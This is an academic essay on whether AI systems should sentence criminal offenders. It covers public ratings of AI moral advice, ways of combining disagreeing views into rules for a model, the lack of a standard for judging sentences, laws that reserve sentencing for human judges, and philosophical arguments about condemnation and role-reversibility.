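### Better advice than a newspaper ethicist?

People often like the moral advice that models give. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but saw no significant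 difference in nuance. In an earlier part of the research, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues got a similar result when they asked 286 people to compare ten pairs of moral evaluations, one in each pair by a person and one by an AI. The Psychologist reports that participants tended to rate the AI's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy.

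These results undermine the claim that people will always find a machine's moral reasoning crude or cold. They are also some evidence that the advice is good, since readers can notice when advice ignores an obvious fact or contradicts itself, but they don't show that it is right.

People tend to approve of verdicts they already agree with. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that this tendency and people's general attitude to AI both affect how they judge an AI's moral verdicts. A model could therefore get high ratings by giving verdicts that match what people already believe. Such ratings would have the same weakness as Delphi's accuracy score, since both would measure agreement with the raters.

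Writing style may also explain part of the preference. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, makes this argument about their experiment, in which undergraduates wrote the human answers. Appiah writes far better than most undergraduates, so the comparison with him is more impressive. But he is one columnist, and he writes to interest newspaper readers, not to be rated highly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution because the questions Appiah answers are so difficult.

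Punishment adds another difficulty, because the people who rate a prison sentence don't have to serve it. A prisoner can't ignore a bad sentence the way a reader can ignore bad advice in a column. A system that learned to please the public might learn to be harsh, which is Thomsen's worry about penal populism. A fluent explanation could also make a harsh sentence look thoughtful.

Researchers could measure how much an explanation's style affects people's ratings by showing them the burglar's twelve-month sentence with a plain explanation and with a polished one, and a four-year sentence with an equally polished explanation. If people rated the four-year sentence as highly as the twelve-month one, the ratings would be weak evidence about the sentences themselves. Even if people clearly preferred twelve months, a retributivist would need an argument that the burglar deserved it, and a deterrence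 theorist would need evidence that it prevented burglaries.

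## Methods for setting an AI system's rules when people disagree

Delphi's makers trained it on 1.7 million judgements, so nobody could read its values as a list. Developers can instead write a system's rules down, which lets people inspect them and object before the system punishes anyone. Someone still has to combine many people's views into one set of rules, and how hard this is depends on how much those people disagree and about what.

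### How far people disagree about punishment

Legal scholars used to assume that people agree on almost nothing about deserved punishment. *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, by Robinson and Kurzban, tested that assumption by asking people to rank 24 crime stories by how much punishment each deserved. According to a review by the legal scholar Orin Kerr in the online journal Jotwell, the stories covered theft, assault, robbery, rape and several kinds of homicide, and some involved self-defence, duress or insanity.

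Participants put the crime stories in nearly the same order. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) measures this agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)] when *m* people rank *n* items. *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each item's total rank and the average total. *W* is 1 if everyone gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.95 for the crime stories, about the same as when people compare the brightness of groups of spots. By comparison, it was 0.52 when readers of a travel magazine ranked eight destinations and 0.095 when economists ranked the top 20 journals in their own field.

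Part of this agreement comes from the choice of stories. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban later explained in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* (2010) that the study used only facts they expected people to judge alike. In one story, a thief took a clock radio from a car. They say people would have agreed less if he had taken the ashes of the owner's father, because people differ on what such ashes are worth. When Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 12 stories about matters such as drunk driving, drugs, prostitution and late-term abortion, the answers varied widely.

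Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) reply in *A Core of Agreement* that the "core" of shared judgements by design excludes whatever people fight about in politics. Americans disagree about whether a battered woman who kills her sleeping husband is a murderer, and whether a man who persists while a woman repeatedly objects is a rapist. Murder and rape may be core crimes, but people can't rank a case as murder until they agree that it was murder. Braman and colleagues conclude that such agreement is no guide to reforming the law.

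For someone designing a sentencing system, both sides are partly right. The theft of a laptop and a ring from an empty house resembles the stories people agreed about, so a system that ranked it above shoplifting and below armed robbery would offend few people. Robinson and colleagues argue against ignoring such judgements, because people are less willing to defer to a criminal law that regularly does what they consider unjust. But a system for a whole society would also have to sentence the woman who killed her husband, and its designers can't learn how to do that from the ranking study.

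Agreement on how crimes rank also doesn't settle how long sentences should be. Suppose the harshest sentence is 180 months (15 years), each of 24 crimes gets a different whole number of months, and burglary is the eighth least serious. Burglary could then get anything from 8 to 164 months without changing the order. Robinson, in *Judgments about Justice as a Human Universal*, answers that people can distinguish many cases but there are only so many meaningfully different punishments, so each case must end up with a specific sentence. That works only if people can rank enough cases to fill the scale, including the disputed ones, and only after someone has chosen the harshest punishment. Jones and colleagues accept that every society has to make that choice, whether it chooses the death penalty, life imprisonment or 15 years.

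People may also disagree about the kind of punishment, which Darley (2010), in *Realism on Change in Moral Intuitions*, distinguishes from how wrong a crime is. And they can agree on the length of a sentence but not on the reason for it. Two people might both give the burglar 24 months, one because he deserves it and the other to keep him out of people's houses. If he then broke his back in prison and could never burgle again, only the second would release him. A system given only the agreed number would have no basis for deciding whether to release him.

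### A chatbot with rules from the public

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write rules for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used Anthropic's method of training a model with a "constitution", a written list of principles. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle on the list, and the developers train the model on these choices.

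The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants read statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything.

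They did not choose among the remaining statements by simply counting votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups who tended to vote alike, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then gave each statement *s* a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

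Suppose that 95 per cent of the larger group but only 40 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76 per cent of all participants then support it, but its score, the product of the two groups' shares, is only 0.38, below the cut-off of 0.723. Since neither share can exceed 1, every statement that passed had the support of at least 72.3 per cent of each group.

As in Virginia, the cut-off was set to meet a target. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers went down the public's list until they also had 95. Merging and rewording these left a constitution of 75 rules.

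The smaller group could therefore block a rule it disliked, but could not get one adopted against the larger group's wishes. Two of the examples the researchers used to start the voting are not among the 75 rules. One said the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other said it should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful.

A minority could block a rule only if the software identified it as a group. In a national survey on punishment, for example, the software might split the few per cent of people who have been in prison between two large groups. A rule that nearly all of them opposed could then still pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates the protection for the smaller of the two groups but fairly describes what could happen to former prisoners.

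Participants mostly agreed with one another. For half of the statements, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was at least 75 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may share a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Agreeing that an AI system should be fair, for example, is easier than agreeing on how to treat a burglar fairly.

Several of the 75 rules also fit badly with punishing anyone. One favours the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", and another the response "least likely to judge and condemn users". Others favour being helpful and law-abiding. If a court asked such a model to sentence the burglar, some rules would support refusing and others complying. The researchers left the model to resolve such conflicts, and say these trade-offs will need much more human input.

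Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On political questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum. The researchers attributed this to the model declining to answer more often. Declining may be right for a chatbot, but a court must decide what happens to a convicted burglar.

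In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their answers with its written rules, the Model Spec. The company still made the final decisions, changing some of the rules in response and leaving others as they were.

### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Participants in Anthropic's experiment voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for groups that do exchange views and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that the legitimacy of rules depends on free and reasoned discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*.

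Each member of a small group, usually about five people, writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many group statements. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting procedure uses the predictions to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system writes new versions based on their criticisms.

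The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues got similar results with a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

Minority views fared differently here than in Anthropic's experiment. An analysis of the wording found that successful statements followed the majority's position but included points from people who disagreed with it. For example, a group discussing burglary might agree on a statement that most members favour prison, some would rather the burglar met the homeowner, and all think he should repay her. The statement could show a legislature that everyone accepts repayment, but mentioning the people who wanted a meeting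 would not change the burglar's prison sentence.

In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues discuss the familiar problem that wide participation, serious deliberation and equal treatment tend to conflict in public discussion. They suggest that AI mediators could ease this conflict, since software can run thousands of small discussions at once. A state that used this method to set sentences for burglary, for example, would still need a way to combine the thousands of statements it produced.

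### One burglary, five ways of counting

Suppose that in a survey about what the burglar should get, 40 per cent of people say 60 months in prison, 35 per cent say 24 months, and 25 per cent want a restorative meeting with the owner of the ring instead of prison.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Plurality (the most popular answer wins) | 60 months |
| Average | 32.4 months |
| Median (the middle answer) | 24 months |
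| Head-to-head votes between each pair of answers | 24 months |
| Prison only if 80 per cent of people support it | No prison |

The average is 0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 24 + 0.25 × 0 = 32.4 months, a sentence nobody proposed. It counts people who wanted a meeting as asking for zero months and leaves out the meeting. Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If everyone who wanted 60 months had asked for 120, the average would have risen to 56.4, while the median would have stayed at 24.

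In head-to-head votes, a 24-month sentence beats a 60-month sentence by 60 per cent to 40, as long as the people who oppose prison prefer a shorter term to a longer one. It also beats no prison by 75 per cent to 25, if the people who want 60 months prefer 24 months to no prison. Under the 80 per cent threshold, the burglar avoids prison because only 75 per cent of people want him there.

Each method reflects a view about what the state owes to people who disagree. Plurality imposes the largest group's preferred sentence, even though 60 per cent of people think it too long. The median limits the effect of exaggerated answers, but it would still be 24 months if a quarter of the population regarded prison as an atrocity. A high threshold puts the burden of proof on those who want to imprison someone, much as a criminal trial does, so a minority can block a punishment that most people think is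 deserved.

Voting on the method doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to decide how to count that vote too, and people who want 60 months have a reason to prefer plurality. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, suggests looking for principles widely regarded as fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. That would rule out counting homeowners' answers twice. But plurality, the median and the threshold all count each person's answer once, and they give the burglar 60 months, 24 months and no prison, respectively.

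### Methods from the study of moral uncertainty

Philosophers have worked on a related problem, which is what a person should do when she is unsure which moral theory is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness when theories can be compared. She gives each theory a probability, asks how good each option is according to that theory, and chooses the option with the highest weighted total:

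EC(*A*) = Σ *p*(*T*ᵢ) × CWᵢ(*A*)

Here *p*(*T*ᵢ) is the probability that theory *T*ᵢ is right, and CWᵢ(*A*) is how choiceworthy option *A* is under that theory. To apply this to the burglary, one could use the survey shares as probabilities and score each option out of ten from each group's point of view. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Group wanting 60 months (0.40) | Group wanting 24 months (0.35) | Group wanting a meeting (0.25) | Total |
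|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.70 |
| 24 months | 6 | 10 | 4 | 6.90 |
| Meeting, no prison | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.25 |

On these scores the burglar gets 24 months. But suppose the people who want a meeting regard imprisonment as a grave wrong, so they think much more is at stake and their scores should be tripled. The total for 24 months rises to 8.90 and the total for a meeting to 9.25, so he stays out of prison. The survey doesn't show whether to triple their scores, because it has no common unit for comparing how much each group thinks is at stake. Asking people how strongly they feel would give them all a reason to exaggerate.

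Using survey shares as probabilities also needs justification. If 40 per cent of people want 60 months, it doesn't follow that there is a 40 per cent chance that 60 months is the right sentence. Those people may never have thought about it, or they may all have read the same misleading newspaper story. A state might still weight views by the number of people who hold them, but its reason would have to be that people deserve an equal say.

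Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different approach, an imaginary "moral parliament" to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates then bargain and vote. If the survey's shares set the number of delegates, 40 would want 60 months, 35 would want 24 months, and 25 would want a meeting. They would bargain over many kinds of case at once. The delegates who favour meetings might accept 60 months for people who break into occupied homes at night, in return for meetings when a first offender steals from an empty house and the victim agrees. Because delegates who care intensely about one kind of case can trade votes on another, nobody needs to put a number on how strongly each side feels.

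A parliament of this kind needs a voting rule, though. Under simple majority rule, the delegates who want 24 months and those who want a meeting could combine their 60 votes and ignore the other 40. Bostrom suggested that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so that even a small party has something to offer. The parliament would also need an agenda and delegates who represent their side faithfully. A government could use language models as delegates, but if their training made them better at arguing for rehabilitation than for retribution, or the reverse, that imbalance would affect every bargain.

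### Is there a standard for a good sentence?

A society would want to know whether its system sentenced people well, however it chose the rules. Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that there is not yet a plausible and usable standard for judging this. He imagines a court choosing between two sentencing algorithms solely on the quality of their sentences, assuming the court has already dealt with bias, secrecy and cost.

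A court could choose the algorithm that comes closer to what human judges would do, but this standard can favor an algorithm that repeats their bias. If a biased judge would give an offender eight months and an unbiased one six, an algorithm that recommended six would be rated lower than one that recommended eight, although six is the better sentence. Hospitals hope that software for reading scans will find what radiologists miss, and Ryberg sees no reason to expect less of sentencing algorithms.

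It could instead prefer the algorithm whose sentences fit the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg thinks this is right in principle but of little use in practice, because philosophers don't agree on the best theory and none of the leading theories is precise enough to set exact sentences. A utilitarian usually lacks the evidence to choose between a six-month sentence and a seven-month one. Retributivists have said a lot about ranking crimes but much less about how severely to punish any one of them.

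Many theorists of different schools agree that courts punish too harshly, so a court could choose the more lenient of two algorithms. That works if one algorithm is milder in every case, but Ryberg gives an example in which neither is. One algorithm gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, the other gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. He knows of no retributivist who has explained how to compare the two sets of sentences.

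A numerical example shows the same difficulty. Suppose each of the three offenders deserves two months. The algorithm that gives 3, 6 and 8 months imposes 11 undeserved months in total and the other imposes 10, so the other looks better. But squaring each excess before adding, as with the four judges earlier, gives totals of 53 and 54, which reverses the order. Two of the three offenders would also prefer the algorithm that imposes 11 undeserved months.

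Ryberg does not claim that all comparisons are impossible. A court could reject an algorithm that gave every thief a life sentence. The shared rankings of core crimes provide a somewhat stronger test, since almost anyone would think an algorithm was wrong if it regularly punished shoplifting more than armed robbery. But many unjust systems could pass that test, including one that ranked crimes perfectly and made every sentence twice as long as is just.

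*Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later chapter by Ryberg, compares an algorithm with a judge and finds that the lack of a standard is equally a problem for both. If nobody can say whether a burglar should get six months or eight, nobody can show that a judge who gives eight does better than a program that gives six. A company can't prove that its program sentences more justly than judges do, either. The problem also affects systems that only advise judges, because nobody can tell whether a recommendation improved a sentence without knowing which of the two sentences was better.

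Someone who wants to keep human judges needs a different argument. She might say that whoever proposes the change bears the burden of proof, especially when one system would repeat its mistakes in every courtroom, or that a defendant should be able to argue with the person who sentences him and the public should know whom to hold responsible. These are good reasons, but they concern how a court reaches a sentence and who answers for it, so they would apply even if the algorithm's sentences were slightly better.

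### Written rules and actual behaviour

Even if a legislature settled every question about rules, it might not get the punishments it chose, because a language model may not follow its rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether their model followed the public's constitution. When they showed it one of the public's principles, it tended to agree, while the model with Anthropic's constitution tended to disagree. But a model can endorse a rule in conversation and break it in its next answer.

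*C3AI* (2025) tested how closely such models follow particular principles, which it said researchers had not yet investigated. The trained models did well with principles about what to avoid but worse with principles about what to aim for. This is a problem for the public's constitution, since more than half of its rules describe qualities an answer should have. For a sentencing system, the result suggests that "do not mention the defendant's religion" would be a safer instruction than "be merciful where mercy is due".

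When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, an instruction much like the one about mercy, it dismissed the sympathetic facts as legally irrelevant. A court would also need a model to stay within the limits set by a legislature. If a model sentenced 20,000 burglars a year and exceeded a 24-month limit in 1% of cases, 200 burglars a year would get an unlawful sentence.

A state could enforce a 24-month cap on burglary sentences from outside the model, with ordinary software that rejects any longer sentence. If a rule required the model to give proper weight to a burglar's care for his dying mother, the software could check only that the model had mentioned her. Only someone who read the case and had a view about how much that care should count could tell whether the model had followed the rule.

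## Laws that reserve punishment for human judges

Even if a legislature could settle every rule for an AI system, it might still want a person to pass sentence. Several recent laws and guidelines for courts reflect that preference. They differ in legal force. Some prohibit AI systems from deciding cases, while others only require a human to supervise them.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, classifies some AI systems as "high-risk." Its Annex III lists any system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular case, which would include a program that proposed a fourteen-month sentence for a burglar.

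Under the EU AI Act, courts may use a high-risk AI system if it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Article 14 says the people who oversee the system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to remain aware that people tend to rely on such output too much.

The EU AI Act's clearest statement against AI judges is in its preamble, where *Recital 61* (2024) allows AI to support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain why the EU passed a law and help courts interpret it, but they are not binding by themselves. The Act's list of banned practices does not include sentencing by AI.

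A separate 2016 EU directive on personal data in criminal justice comes closer to a ban. It requires member states to prohibit fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone, unless a law authorises them and gives that person at least the right to human intervention. A parliament could therefore allow automated sentencing without breaking the directive, as long as the burglar could ask for a person to step in. National constitutions might still forbid automated sentencing.

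The Act's requirements for high-risk court systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies software that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not software that transcribes hearings or assigns cases by workload. Requiring a human to approve the output is not enough to avoid this classification. However, the draft exempts a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists facts she has not addressed, provided it doesn't suggest what to conclude from them. Such a program could flag that a draft sentencing decision never mentions a burglar's dying mother, leaving the judge to decide how much weight to give that fact. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final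 form, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

A record-clearing program like Pennsylvania's would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The EU would then regulate AI advice to a judge more strictly than a fully automatic decision under a simple rule. That makes some sense, since legislators have already made the moral choices in the simple rule, and anyone can read them.

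Two United Nations documents go further than the Act but have less force. One is a set of guidelines for courts that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, launched in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) describes the guidelines as a benchmark for national standards. Their 15 principles include human oversight, and Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025) reports that UNESCO wants AI to assist judges and never replace them.

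Margaret Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's independent expert on judges and lawyers, examined AI in judicial systems in her report *Independence of judges and lawyers* and concluded that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Her report is not binding, but the right itself is in a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The treaty, adopted in 1966, does not mention human judges, presumably because nobody then expected machines to judge cases. The legal article *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human being") argues that the Covenant and the European Convention on Human Rights implicitly require a human judge, and that states should make this requirement explicit.

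"Access" could mean that a human judge must pass the sentence or only that the burglar can appeal to one. The difference would matter a great deal, because a right of appeal helps only those who use it, and most Americans who could have petitioned to clear their records never did.

India's proposed rules are the strictest. The Supreme Court of India released its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* on 3 June and opened it to comments until 20 June, according to Shrivastava's *Human Primacy in the Age of Algorithms* (2026). IAS Gyan's *Supreme Court Draft AI Rules 2026 Explained* reports that the draft would ban AI from deciding outcomes, bail or sentences, and from producing scores that predict whether someone will reoffend. Under the draft, judges could not lawfully receive an AI version of Virginia's risk score, even as advice.

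In April 2026 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat barred the use of AI for decision-making, judicial reasoning, preparing judgments and "bail/sentencing considerations", according to LiveLaw's *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*. The policy covers every judicial officer in the state.

| Rule | Legal force | Could an AI system pass the sentence? |
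|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but the high-risk requirements start in December 2027 | No article forbids it, though a recital opposes it |
| UNESCO guidelines | Advisory | No |
| UN expert's report | Advisory reading of a binding treaty | Not without access to a human judge |
| India's draft regulations | None until adopted, then binding | No |
| Gujarat High Court policy | In force for the state's judges | No, and it may not advise on the sentence |

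China's 2022 opinion forbids AI to decide cases. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* reports that Canada's Judicial Council prohibits judges from delegating decisions to AI.

Parliaments can repeal laws and ignore guidelines, so anyone who wants to keep human judges needs good reasons as well as laws. One way to test those reasons is to imagine that a legislature has openly voted to let an AI system sentence burglars, and that its sentences are better than judges' sentences. Ryberg doubts that anyone could currently show that they were better, but assuming they are sets aside every objection to bad software and leaves only the objections that would apply even to a machine that judged well.

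### Who condemns the burglar?

Sentencing a burglar means telling him how wrong his burglary was, and that requires someone to tell him. The philosopher Isaac Taylor builds an argument on this point in *Justice by Algorithm* (2023). He imagines two judges, Judge Judy, who thinks about each case and chooses a sentence, and Judge Joe, who always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, whose sentences are as good as Judy's.

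When Judy gives one burglar twelve months and another six, she expresses her view that the first burglary was worse. Joe has no view about either burglary. He is responsible for choosing to rely on ProTRACTOR, and people can ask him to justify that choice, but they can't sensibly ask him why a particular burglar got twelve months. Taylor concludes that Joe, at least, doesn't condemn anyone through the sentences he gives.

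Condemnation matters to victims as well as offenders. Taylor draws on the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, who argued that a state that leaves serious crimes unpunished seems to accept them. When a court condemns the burglary, it shows the owner of the ring that her community takes her rights seriously. A neighbour's sympathy would not show her this, because he speaks only for himself.

Taylor proposes "meaningful public control", which means that people who act on behalf of the political community must control sentencing decisions and be responsible for them. They could be judges, but they could also be officials at a public agency who design the program. Taylor thinks that requiring judges to control every sentence demands too much, since they may not understand a complex program or may trust it too readily. He also thinks that control by just any human is not enough, because a programmer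 at a private company has no standing to condemn a burglar on behalf of everyone else.

The imagined system could therefore pass Taylor's test without a judge. If a public agency decided that burglary of an occupied home deserves twice the punishment of burglary of an empty one, and built the system to sentence that way, the agency would be condemning the worse burglary more severely. Countries with mandatory sentences already accept something like this. In England, a judge must give a convicted murderer a life sentence whatever she thinks of the case, and few people would say that the sentence fails to condemn him.

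But the argument would exclude many systems that sentence well. A system trained on past cases could find its own pattern for deciding which burglaries are worse. If no official understood that pattern, no official would have chosen the condemnation the sentence expressed. Taylor's principle would also require the government to give any private developer strict specifications. He accepts that a company could develop the system under effective democratic control, but wonders why a government that could specify the program so exactly would need the company.

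Taylor's argument applies better to condemnation than to mercy. Officials can condemn a kind of burglary in advance because what makes it wrong is much the same from case to case, but they can't feel concern for a man they have never heard of. A legislature that accepted his principle might let software set the sentence a burglar deserves and still want a person to consider whether to reduce it out of mercy.

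A state may also lose the standing to condemn crimes in which it is complicit, an argument Taylor cites from the philosopher Tommie Shelby. Suppose the burglar had grown up in state care and become addicted there because staff ignored the dealers at the gate. Neither a judge nor a machine could restore the state's standing to condemn him. Taylor would still want judges, or the officials who design a sentencing program, to control sentencing on the public's behalf in such a country, because that may make the system's contradictions easier to see.

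### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, two American law professors, think the usual defence of human judges, that they catch errors machines miss, will become less convincing as machines improve. In their 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they offer a defence that doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes.

They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be liable to have similar decisions made about them. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a man of burglary could later be a defendant herself, with him on the jury. She judges him as an equal and may think that she could have ended up in his place. An AI system can't go to prison, lose its children or have a landlord check its criminal record.

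This is the strongest argument for human judges over the imagined system, because neither better sentencing nor a vote in the legislature would make the system liable to punishment.

A critic could answer that the roles of judge and defendant are hardly reversible now. A judge of 58 with a pension is very unlikely to break into a house to pay for heroin, and knows that she is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that the same law would still apply to her if she did. The critic could then point out that the system would also sentence any legislator who authorised it and later burgled a house, so people subject to its decisions would still have made the rules.

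That answer works for rules, but legislators vote on burglary in general. Under full delegation, nobody who could stand in the burglar's place would look at his particular case. Nussbaum's merciful judge chooses a milder sentence partly because she knows she might have done no better had she lived the offender's life. Role-reversibility explains why she can have that thought, but it doesn't guarantee that she will. A judge who has never been poor may find it easier to imagine herself as the homeowner than as the burglar.

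Keeping human judges could also mean more undeserved punishment. Suppose that judges give burglars an average of two undeserved months in prison and the AI system gives them one. In a country that sentences 10,000 burglars a year, those burglars would serve 10,000 more months in total under human judges. Many of them would probably give up being judged by an equal to get home a month earlier. Taylor mentions a suggestion by the writer Pamela McCorduck that members of disadvantaged groups might prefer an impartial computer to a judge who may be biased against them. A state could let each defendant choose, which would respect his own view of how much equality matters. But this would not settle what the state owes the victim, who may want a person to condemn the crime.

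### The weight of a verdict

In the January 2026 film *Mercy*, an AI judge gives a police officer 90 minutes to lower his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent. If he fails, the court executes him. Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, used the film in an essay that year to argue that a score leaves out much of what judgment involves.

A program can report how much doubt there is, but Chakravarti argues that jurors must also work out what kind of doubt they have, and whether they need to talk longer or the evidence is too weak. They think about what the verdict will do to the defendant and the victim, which may be painful. She regards this discomfort as part of the task because, by convicting, a jury shows it is willing to answer for the punishment that follows.

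She draws on research by the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the idea of reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared making a judgment they thought belonged to God. Whitman also suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict gave jurors "moral comfort", since twelve people could share the responsibility.

This history weakens the argument somewhat. Unanimity lightens the burden on each person, so if unanimity is acceptable, the burden's value can't be proportional to how heavily each person feels it. People also feel the burden less often than courtroom dramas suggest. Most felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, so no jury had to agonise over them. A judge who has sentenced several thousand burglars may feel little when she sentences the next.

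The imagined system already gives better sentences, so the fact that discomfort might make people slower to punish harshly can't count against it. The remaining idea is that a community should not do something terrible to a person unless somebody is prepared to say "I did this". That idea is very powerful for an execution, fairly strong for twenty years in prison, and much weaker for 40 hours of unpaid work. Few people think anyone must feel troubled about imposing a parking fine. Chakravarti's argument therefore gives a state more reason to reserve severe punishments for human judges than to reserve all punishments for them.

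### The case for accepting an AI judge

The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a test for AI judges in his 2019 essay *Chief Justice Robots*. He imagines a program that competes against human judges at writing opinions. If it regularly wins, and its owners can protect it from hackers, Volokh thinks people should in principle accept it as a judge. He doesn't think it matters that the opinions don't come from human judgment.

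He reasons that people already evaluate judges by what they produce. Nobody can look inside a judge's mind to see whether she understood the case, so lawyers read her opinion and ask whether it is persuasive. If the program's opinion is more persuasive, a critic who rejects it because a program wrote it seems to hold it to a standard that no human judge has had to meet.

The war crimes experiment shows the weakness of this test. Only a comparison of many decisions revealed that the defendant's character had influenced the judges, so a panel that read a single opinion could have found it excellent. A competition that evaluates opinions one at a time would miss the same fault in a program.

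The problem is worse in sentencing, because a skilled writer could produce a convincing opinion for giving the burglar either six months or twelve. A defender of Volokh could improve the test by having the panel read a hundred of the program's decisions together, including pairs of cases that differ only in the defendant's race or manners. That would be a much better test than any judge now faces, but a panel of retributivists and a panel of deterrence theorists might still choose different winners.

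The imagined system would pass Volokh's test if it explained its sentences well, but the test doesn't address Taylor's question about who condemns the burglar. Volokh could answer that a human judge has special standing only because the law appointed her, and a legislature could appoint a program too. This is convincing about the power to make a sentence legally valid, but less so about condemnation. A judge can explain and defend her decision as her own, whereas a program's explanation commits nobody unless an official adopts it.

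Vincent Chiao, who proposed predicting sentences from past ones, argues that critics of AI compare software with an ideal judge, patient and impartial, when they should compare it with existing courts. Real courts often decide bail and sentences in minutes, with little information. Defendants can rarely find out how a judge weighed the factors in their case, and have no general right to make her weigh them differently. Chiao grants that a program may be biased or hard to understand, but asks whether it is more so than the people it would replace.

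Bail is a good example for opponents of these laws. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on decisions from New York City and estimated in 2018 that it could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent without any rise in crime. They also found that it could reduce both crime and racial disparities in jail. These results come from simulations, and bail judges are supposed to predict what a defendant will do, whereas a sentencing judge also has to decide what the defendant deserves. Still, anyone who rejects such a system ought to explain to the people in jail why having a human decide justifies the time they spend there.

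Chiao expects the greatest gains in routine cases, where courts now take the least care. He also wants a specialised regulator to check the software, because defendants and their lawyers are unlikely to understand its statistics. Such checks would protect defendants who never think to complain, but would not give them a chance to argue that the system had misjudged them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a reply to Chiao, accepts that an incremental improvement is worth having but points out that nobody can recognise one without knowing what sentencing is meant to achieve. It proposes comparing humans and machines by whether they can make a legitimate sentencing decision. *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?*, a short companion piece on the Leiden Law Blog, rates the two as about equally bad on transparency and bias. It gives human judges the advantage in delivering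 a moral message, because a judge can address the offender as one moral agent to another.

Chiao's comparison applies to that advantage too. A judge who reads out a sentence in two minutes, after a plea that the lawyers negotiated without her, may convey almost no moral message. Defenders of human judging tend to describe Judge Judy. If a country's judges are more like Judge Joe, it can only choose whether a program's sentences are issued in a judge's name, unless it pays for judges who have time to think.

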